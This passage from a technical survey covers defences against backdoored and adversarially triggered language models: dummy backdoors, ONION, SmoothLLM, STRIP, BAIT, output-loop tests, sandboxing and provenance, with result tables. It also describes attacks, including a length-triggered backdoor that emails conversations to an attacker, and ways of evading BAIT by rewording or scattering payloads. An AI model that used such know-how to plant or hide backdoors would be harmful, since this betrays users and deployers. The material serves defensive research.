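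To repair a model that gives harmful replies when triggered, the defender first fine-tunes it on 200 harmful requests that contain a dummy trigger, each paired with a harmful answer. The defender also mixes in ordinary refusals so that the model doesn't lose its general caution. The defender then fine-tunes the model on 200 requests with the same dummy trigger, now paired with refusals.

Iwahana and colleagues based their implementation on BackdoorLLM, a public benchmark from 2025 that covers poisoned data, poisoned weights, manipulated activations and corrupted reasoning. The table compares defences against three backdoors that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned from poisoned data. The last column shows how helpful the ordinary answers of the model with the random-string backdoor were after each defence, scored out of 10.

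| Defence | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 92.9% | 77.8% | 5.30 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.6% | 87.9% | 24.2% | 5.40 |
| Pruning the smallest weights | 74.8% | 91.9% | 70.7% | 5.49 |
| Rounding weights to 4 bits | 82.8% | 87.9% | 68.7% | 5.12 |
| Internal consistency training (CROW) | 75.8% | 90.9% | 76.8% | 5.16 |
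| Adversarial training on activations (BEEAR) | 8.1% | 58.6% | 16.2% | 1.59 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.0% | 7.1% | 2.0% | 5.44 |

The results were similar on Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but on Mistral the helpfulness score fell by 0.4 to 0.6 points. Each attack success rate is based on 99 requests, and any reply without a recognised refusal phrase counted as a success.

The main weakness is that the defender has to know what the attacker wants the model to do. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests. Kim and Lee's results are hard to reconcile with this, because their defensive triggers produced random words and still neutralised a backdoor that produced abuse. The two methods use different losses and different payloads, and it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results. Iwahana and colleagues suggest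 planting several dummy backdoors for different purposes, which would take more computation and might make the model less helpful. They did not test against an attacker who designs a backdoor to change activations in an unusual direction.

### Training against adversarial triggers

Removing a backdoor doesn't protect a model from universal adversarial triggers, since these work on untampered models. The standard way to harden a model is adversarial training. The developer searches for a trigger with the model's own gradients, trains the model to answer correctly when that trigger is present, and searches again:

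$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, L\big(f(x;\theta),y\big) \;+\; \max_{t}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, L\big(f(t \oplus x;\theta),y\big)$$

The first term preserves accuracy on ordinary inputs. The second is the loss under the worst trigger the search can find for the current weights.

One round of finding a trigger and training the model to ignore it is rarely enough. Wallace and colleagues found triggers of about equal strength from different random starting points, so a model trained to ignore one may still be vulnerable to the others. Each new search also takes far more computation than an ordinary training step, which takes one forward and one backward pass per example.

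The resulting robustness is also limited by the strength of the search used in training. Wang and Qi's search, for example, succeeded far more often than GCG against the same Llama2-7B-Chat model. A developer who had trained against GCG's triggers might never have seen the ones Wang and Qi's search found.

Searching over activations takes much less computation than searching over tokens, because the developer can adjust activations in small steps. BEEAR, a 2024 method, looks for a single change to the model's activations that causes bad behaviour on many inputs, then trains the model to behave well despite that change. It was designed to remove backdoors, and its results above were uneven. It nearly removed the random-string backdoor but cut the helpfulness score from 5.30 to 1.59. With the Shakespearean trigger, helpfulness fell by only about half a point, but the backdoor still worked 58.6%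 of the time.

### Tracing a bad output to its source

A team that sees its model misbehave can search for the training examples responsible by finding those whose gradients point in much the same direction as the gradient of the loss on the bad output. Training on those examples made the output more likely. This search reverses the calculation that Wallace, Zhao and colleagues used to create concealed poison, and it could expose such poison, which a text search for the trigger would miss.

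Tracing a bad output back to the poisoned examples works well only if the team saved copies of the weights during training, because once a model has learned the backdoor, those examples have a low loss and small gradients. The team also needs an instance of the bad output, so tracing can't find a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

### Do the defences generalise?

Most of these defences did well in their inventors' own experiments. In a 2026 study of the fine-tuning lifecycle, Li and colleagues tested attacks and defences under the same conditions. They sorted both into three phases: before fine-tuning, when an attacker might poison the base weights; during it, when the data or the training service is exposed; and after it, when people merge weights and share adapters. They then tested defences against attacks from other phases and found that a defence built for a single phase rarely worked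 outside it.

GradSentry is a filter that scores training examples, so it can't detect a backdoor that was already in the downloaded model. Defensive poisoning and dummy backdoors have a better chance of working against such a backdoor because they act on the model's behaviour, but their main tests used backdoors learned from poisoned data.

Li and colleagues also found that a defence's success depends on the model's architecture and on whether the model has already had safety training. Attacks that edit weights worked on earlier models but had less effect on modern open-weight ones. Other researchers had reported that backdoors carried over almost perfectly from one language to another in larger models, but they did not carry over at all in models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. A low attack success rate after a repair may therefore partly reflect an attack that suits the model poorly, so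 a team needs to confirm that the backdoor works on its own model before crediting the defence.

Fine-tuning on entirely harmless examples can also compromise a model's safety training and weaken its refusals, as it did for instruction-following models in the same study. Even a team that filters its data perfectly therefore still has to repeat its safety tests on the fine-tuned model.

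## Which defences work without access to the weights?

Customers of a closed model can't inspect its weights, compare them with a base model's, or retrain them. They can still change or reject inputs, test the model with queries, and restrict what other software does with its answers. These measures don't remove a backdoor, so they aim to stop the trigger from reaching the model or the payload from affecting anything valuable.

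### Removing odd words

Some input filters look for text that an ordinary writer would be unlikely to produce. They score it by its perplexity, or improbability to a language model:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\Big)$$

Here n is the number of tokens, and p-i is the probability the model gives token i after reading the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. Adding one token with a probability of one in a million to nine such tokens raises the perplexity to about 135. Adding it to 99 such tokens raises the perplexity only to about 55, so a filter that scores a long text as a whole can easily miss the unlikely token.

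Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, got round this by removing one word at a time. A word's suspicion score is the amount by which perplexity falls without it:

$$f_i = \mathrm{PPL}(\text{text}) - \mathrm{PPL}(\text{text without word } i)$$

Suppose the review is "the film is cf lifeless" and its perplexity is 600. The perplexities here are invented.

| Word removed | Perplexity of the rest | Suspicion score |
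|---|---|---|
| the | 640 | −40 |
| film | 690 | −90 |
| is | 650 | −50 |
| cf | 120 | 480 |
| lifeless | 560 | 40 |

With a threshold of 100, the filter deletes "cf" and passes an ordinary negative review to the classifier. ONION computes perplexity with GPT-2, which anyone can download, so the customer needs no access to the classifier's weights. They still need some clean labelled reviews to set the threshold, because a filter that is too strict deletes useful words.

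The table shows ONION's results on BERT with film-review sentences. In the last row, the attacker used Kurita and colleagues' method, including embedding surgery, and the user then fine-tuned the model on clean data.

| Trigger | Attack success without ONION | With ONION |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% | 38% |
| Moderately common word | 100% | 33% |
| Common word | 93% | 39% |
| Fixed sentence | 100% | 76% |
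| Rare word, hardened against fine-tuning | 100% | 62% |

Across three datasets and all the models and attacks, ONION reduced the attack success rate by an average of 56 percentage points and clean accuracy by about one point. In the rare-word test, it missed the trigger in 222 of 912 reviews, and the backdoor worked in all of those. When it deleted the trigger, the classifier still gave the attacker's label 18% of the time, though some of those cases were probably ordinary mistakes. ONION deleted at least one word from 29% of clean reviews. The deleted words were mostly rare, and removing them had little effect on the labels.

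Triggers that are fixed sentences are harder to remove, probably because their words fit together. Deleting one word may leave enough of the sentence to activate the backdoor.

### Triggers that read normally

ONION filters out odd words that may have been inserted as triggers, so it can miss a trigger that is a rare sentence structure or a writing style. According to *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), a backdoor triggered by emotional style still succeeded at least 98% of the time on news articles after ONION filtered them. A backdoor that needs inserted words in several parts of the prompt succeeded 26% to 50% of the time, depending on the model.

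Wen and colleagues tested ONION, a filter that deletes words from the input, on their length-triggered backdoor. At its strictest setting, ONION reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 90.5%. It did so only because the deletions shortened the inputs from 100 tokens to about 90 on average, which took some of them below the length threshold that triggers the backdoor. Deleting that many words at random might have worked as well.

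Perplexity filters can detect GCG's suffixes for the same reason they can detect "cf". A suffix of 20 unrelated tokens stands out even more than a single word, especially if the filter scores the text in short windows. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) found that the search methods of the time had trouble producing suffixes that got past such a filter. It recommends checking flagged prompts further instead of rejecting them outright, since some will be harmless.

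Newer searches produce fluent suffixes, which these filters are worse at catching. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look for a sustained change in the model's uncertainty about its next token. They use the model's uncertainty on the developer's instructions as a baseline, then add up the departures from it as the model reads the user's message. The method flags a message that contains a long run of surprising words, since a single one has little effect on the total.

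The defence was tested on 1,012 optimised attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts with controlled perplexity. It beat the best windowed perplexity filter on all six chat models. On Llama-2-7B it scored 0.88, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance, so it makes many mistakes. It needs the model's probabilities at every point in the prompt, which open-weight models provide but many closed services don't.

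Attacks that people or language models write in plain prose are even harder to detect. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) ran a perplexity filter on 3,000 records of fluent jailbreak attempts, 346 of them successful, and the filter flagged none at any of five thresholds. The filter's inventors had warned that it would fail on such prompts, so the result is mainly a warning to customers who rely on it alone. The readable attacks on AI agents in Hofer and colleagues' experiments would presumably pass the filter too.

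### Perturbing the input and taking a vote

Another approach is to damage the input slightly and see whether the attack survives. *SmoothLLM* (2023) makes N copies of a prompt and changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each at random. It changes characters anywhere in the prompt, because the defender doesn't know whether there is a suffix or where it is. The model answers every copy, and a separate classifier decides which answers are harmful. If Q-j is copy j and J is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the vote is

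$$V = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \dfrac{1}{N}\displaystyle\sum_{j=1}^{N} J\big(\mathrm{LLM}(Q_j)\big) > \gamma \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With γ = 1/2, this is a majority vote. The system then returns one of the answers that agree with the majority. For a film-review classifier, the customer can skip the second classifier and use the most common label.

The method relies on adversarial suffixes being brittle. Suppose a 100-character suffix stops working once five of its characters change, and each character has a 10% chance of changing. The suffix then survives in about 2.4% of copies, and the chance that it works in a majority of ten copies is practically zero. The two-character trigger "cf" has an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) of surviving unchanged in each copy, and works in a majority of ten about 97% of the time. A majority vote can therefore remove a brittle adversarial trigger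 but leave a short backdoor trigger almost unaffected. Triggers based on style or length don't depend on particular characters.

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) criticises SmoothLLM's original guarantee for assuming that an adversarial suffix always fails after a fixed number of changes. Real suffixes don't all behave this way, so the paper replaces the fixed cutoff with a probability of failure.

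Sending ten perturbed copies of each input takes ten times as many queries, and customers usually pay for each query. The perturbations also make harmless requests harder to read, so the answers may get worse. A customer can reduce both problems by perturbing only the inputs that a cheaper filter has flagged.

Paraphrasing the input with another model adds only one step and can break up an adversarial suffix. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, paraphrasing reduced the success rate of attacks on Vicuna and Guanaco to nearly that of the same requests without a suffix. It also reduced the quality of ordinary answers, and an attacker with the model's weights could probably optimise a suffix to survive paraphrasing.

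#### Stability as a warning

A backdoor's resistance to perturbation can reveal it. STRIP, a 2019 method, mixes an input with several unrelated clean texts and measures how much the model's answers vary. It assumes, as *RAP* (2021) explains, that a triggered input keeps the attacker's label as long as the trigger remains. If the model labels a film review positive in all 15 mixtures, the entropy of the labels is 0, compared with 0.69 for eight positive and seven negative labels. An unusually low value is suspicious, although a strongly worded review without a trigger could also produce one.

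STRIP detected Wen and colleagues' length trigger only when the text it added pushed the input over the length threshold. For inputs of 65 to 70 tokens, the average entropy was 0.01 on the backdoored model and 0.79 on a clean one. For inputs of 25 to 34 tokens, the averages were nearly the same, at 1.04 and 0.98.

Wen and colleagues recommend testing for length directly, by giving the model inputs with the same meaning but different lengths and looking for sudden changes in its behaviour. Any customer can do this, but they have to think of length, or any other unusual trigger, before they can test for it.

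### Searching for the payload

Filters and votes work on one input at a time. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2025) instead tests the model itself before anyone relies on it, by searching for the payload rather than the trigger.

A language model learns to predict each token from all the tokens before it, including those it has already written. Poisoned examples therefore teach it both to follow the trigger with the payload and to complete the payload once it has begun. If ordinary answers almost never begin the way the payload does, an answer that begins that way is strong evidence that the trigger was present.

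Bayes' rule shows how strong. Let ε be the poisoned share of the training data, a the probability that a triggered answer starts with certain words, and b the probability that an ordinary answer does:

$$P(\text{triggered} \mid \text{opening words}) = \frac{\varepsilon a}{\varepsilon a + (1-\varepsilon)\,b}$$

With 1% of the data poisoned, a = 1 and b = 1/10,000, the result is 99%. A model that has learned these proportions will continue with the payload even without the trigger in the prompt. If the payload opens with a common word that starts 10% of ordinary answers, the result is only 9%, but it rises as further words make the text more distinctive. Shen and colleagues use similar reasoning to prove a lower bound on the probability of each payload token, assuming that the trigger and payload hardly ever occur in clean data.

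BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of an answer. It places the token after each of 20 harmless prompts, averages the model's next-token probabilities over them, and extends the text up to 20 tokens. If the probabilities are spread over many tokens, it discards that opening. If one token is clearly the most likely, it adds that token. In intermediate cases, it looks one step ahead from each of the five most likely tokens.

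One backdoored model had a payload that began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability of "are" was 0.26 and that of "have" only 0.17, because 20 prompts are too few for an accurate average. The most likely word after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, but "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99, so BAIT chose "have" and recovered the payload. BAIT scores each text by its average token probability and reports a backdoor if any text scores above 0.9.

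#### Results, including on closed models

The tests covered 153 models. BAIT averaged 0.98 on the same scale at separating backdoored models from clean ones in the main comparison, which used 122 open-weight models. Five methods that search for the trigger and payload together, including GCG and Wallace and colleagues' search, averaged about 0.61. BAIT made no errors on 20 larger models with up to 70 billion parameters, and it detected a backdoor made with BadEdit.

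BAIT works on closed services. Shen and colleagues poisoned three OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, through the company's fine-tuning service, using 200 examples, 10% of them poisoned. BAIT scored all three models above 0.99, while three clean fine-tuned models scored well below the detection threshold. It recovered two payloads exactly and five of the seven tokens in the third. The sample was small, and the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves.

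BAIT needs the probabilities of only the most likely next tokens. OpenAI's service returned the top 20, which was enough. BAIT cannot be used with a service that returns only text. The restrictions that hinder trigger searches therefore also prevent customers from using BAIT.

The number of queries is another obstacle. Just testing every opening token from a 32,000-token vocabulary on 20 prompts takes 640,000 predictions. At 1,000 queries a minute, with one prediction per query, that would take almost 11 hours.

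#### Payloads that escape it

BAIT depends on a payload's tokens predicting one another, so the payload has to be a fairly fixed sequence. It would not work against a backdoor that makes a film-review classifier answer "positive", because a one-word payload has no second word to predict. That may be why it failed to flag Wen and colleagues' length-triggered classifiers. Backdoors that produce different insecure code in each answer would also be hard for it to detect.

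Shen and colleagues also tried to evade BAIT by scattering parts of the payload through ordinary training answers, which teaches the model not to complete the payload without the trigger. When they altered 40% of the training data, BAIT's score fell to just below 0.9. The backdoor then worked 91% of the time by their measure, but the model's performance on ordinary prompts fell by a third, and it produced the payload without the trigger 9% of the time.

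Rewording the payload took less effort. With 10% of the data poisoned, the score fell to 0.84 with 10 versions of the same message and 0.53 with 20, and the backdoor worked about half the time. Shen and colleagues consider such a backdoor less harmful, but it may be enough for an attacker who can try twice. With 20% of the data poisoned, the backdoor worked over 90% of the time, and BAIT detected it.

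### Tests that need only text

Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, propose a test for people who can see only a model's replies. They send the model an ordinary message, such as a request for a joke, then send its reply back as the next message, repeating this for up to ten steps. They hope the text will drift towards the data used in fine-tuning and eventually include a trigger.

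The test exposed backdoors in five of six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. Only 19% of the starting messages led to a detection, but a customer needs just one. If each of 20 messages independently had a 19% chance, at least one would succeed 99% of the time, but the chances clearly differed between models, since the test never found the backdoor in one of them. Two of the 25 detections were false alarms. Stopping after four steps removed both and still exposed the backdoors in all five models.

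These conditions strongly favoured the defender. Backdoor examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, so a model that drifted towards that data was almost certain to reach one. Most of those examples concerned stolen credentials, and one of the 20 supposedly neutral messages asked for help with lost credentials. The payloads were also explicit labels that a keyword search could recognise. The method might find almost nothing in a model fine-tuned on 100,000 examples of which only a few hundred were poisoned.

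Hasan and Hossain describe two other tests that need no weights. ICLScan puts solved examples in the prompt, a few of which demonstrate a new trigger chosen by the defender. Backdoored models learn the new trigger much more readily than clean ones, and the test was almost perfectly accurate with 10 to 20 queries. But the defender has to know what kind of payload to demonstrate. Chain-of-Scrutiny prompts the model to reason step by step and checks whether the reasoning supports the answer. It caught over 80% of triggered inputs in most tests, on models that included GPT-4, but it depends on the model reasoning well.

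### Limiting the damage

A customer who can't rule out a backdoor can restrict what a triggered model can do. In Wen and colleagues' test of a chat assistant, the backdoored model wrote a command to email the conversation to an attacker in 75% of trials when the conversation exceeded 700 tokens, and in 1% when it was below 500. The model only writes the command, and other software controls whether it runs. An assistant can't send the message if it has no email tool or can write only to addresses the user has approved.

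A sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to real files or networks, limits the harm an agent can do when it runs code. For actions with serious consequences, such as payments or deletions, the customer can require a person's approval. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* argues that the length-triggered backdoor strengthens the case for requiring approval, despite the delays. Approval helps only if the person looks at each request, which becomes less likely when there are hundreds a day. These limits don't help when the answer itself is harmful, such as a false label on a review.

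The customer can compare the model's answers with a second model's and send disagreements to a person. A triggered backdoor in one model will normally cause a disagreement. If two classifiers are each 92% accurate and make their mistakes independently, they will disagree on about 15% of reviews (2 × 0.92 × 0.08), which the person then has to check.

However, the two models have to be independent, because models fine-tuned from the same poisoned base, or on the same poisoned data, could give the same false answer. Comparison is also less reliable against adversarial triggers, since these can transfer between models, as the trigger "nobody" did among Wallace and colleagues' sentence-pair models.

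### Checking where a model came from

Provenance is the record of a model's origin and later changes. A publisher can sign a weight file by computing a short code from its contents and encrypting the code with a secret key. Anyone who downloads the file can recompute the code and check it against the signature. An edit to even one weight changes the code, so the check would fail if someone altered a few neurons after the publisher signed the file. A signature doesn't protect against a backdoor inserted before signing.

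Records of the base model and training data cover some of that earlier period. If a dataset turns out to contain poison, the records show which models need checking. They can't reveal poison that nobody has noticed, and an attacker who publishes a model can falsify them.

Customers of a closed model never receive the weights file, so they can't check its signature. They can ask the provider to verify the weights it runs, name the base model and announce changes so that customers know when to repeat their own tests. Help Net Security also advises asking providers how they control their sources of training data and check for poisoned data. Customers have to trust the answers unless an outside auditor can confirm them.

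### What only the provider can do

The provider of a closed model holds the weights, the training data and all users' queries. It can run Microsoft's scanner, compare weights with a clean base as Khilar does, filter training examples by their gradients, and repair or harden the model. It can also notice when one account sends thousands of nearly identical prompts, which may be a search for a trigger.

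A provider that offers fine-tuning can also screen each customer's version. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) summarise an adapter in 20 numbers, five for each of four kinds of attention matrix, and train a simple classifier to separate poisoned adapters from clean ones. The classifier made no mistakes on unseen adapters for three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. The method never runs the model, so a provider could check thousands of adapters with little compute. But the classifier has to learn from examples of poisoned adapters, and it may do worse on attacks that differ from them.

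In the table below, the last two columns show who can apply each defence.

| Defence | Access needed | Backdoors | Adversarial triggers | Fine-tuned open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | The input and any public language model | Catches many rare words, but not style or length | Catches gibberish, but not fluent text | Any user | Customer |
| Perturbation and vote | Text queries | Weak against short triggers | Suits brittle triggers | Any user | Customer, at several times the cost |
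| BAIT | Token probabilities | Finds fixed payloads of several words | No use | Any user | Customer, if the service returns probabilities |
| Feeding replies back | Text queries | Worked on heavily poisoned models | No use | Any user | Customer in principle, but untested |
| Permissions, sandbox and approval | Control of the surrounding software | Limit harmful actions, but not false answers | Same | Any user | Customer |
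| Comparison with another model | Queries to an independent model | Good unless both models share the backdoor | Weaker, because triggers can transfer | Any user | Customer |
| Signed weights and training records | The weight file and the publisher's records | Expose later tampering and help trace known poison | No use | Any user, if the publisher supplies them | Provider; customers can ask |
| Gradient-based data filter | Training data and weights | Can remove poisoned examples before training | No use | Whoever trains the model | Provider |
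| Weight comparison and scanning | Reading the weights | Finds some backdoors | No use | Any user; comparison also needs the base model | Provider |
| Repair and adversarial training | Changing the weights | Repair often works if the method suits the backdoor | Adversarial training helps against triggers like those it used | Any user with enough computing power | Provider |
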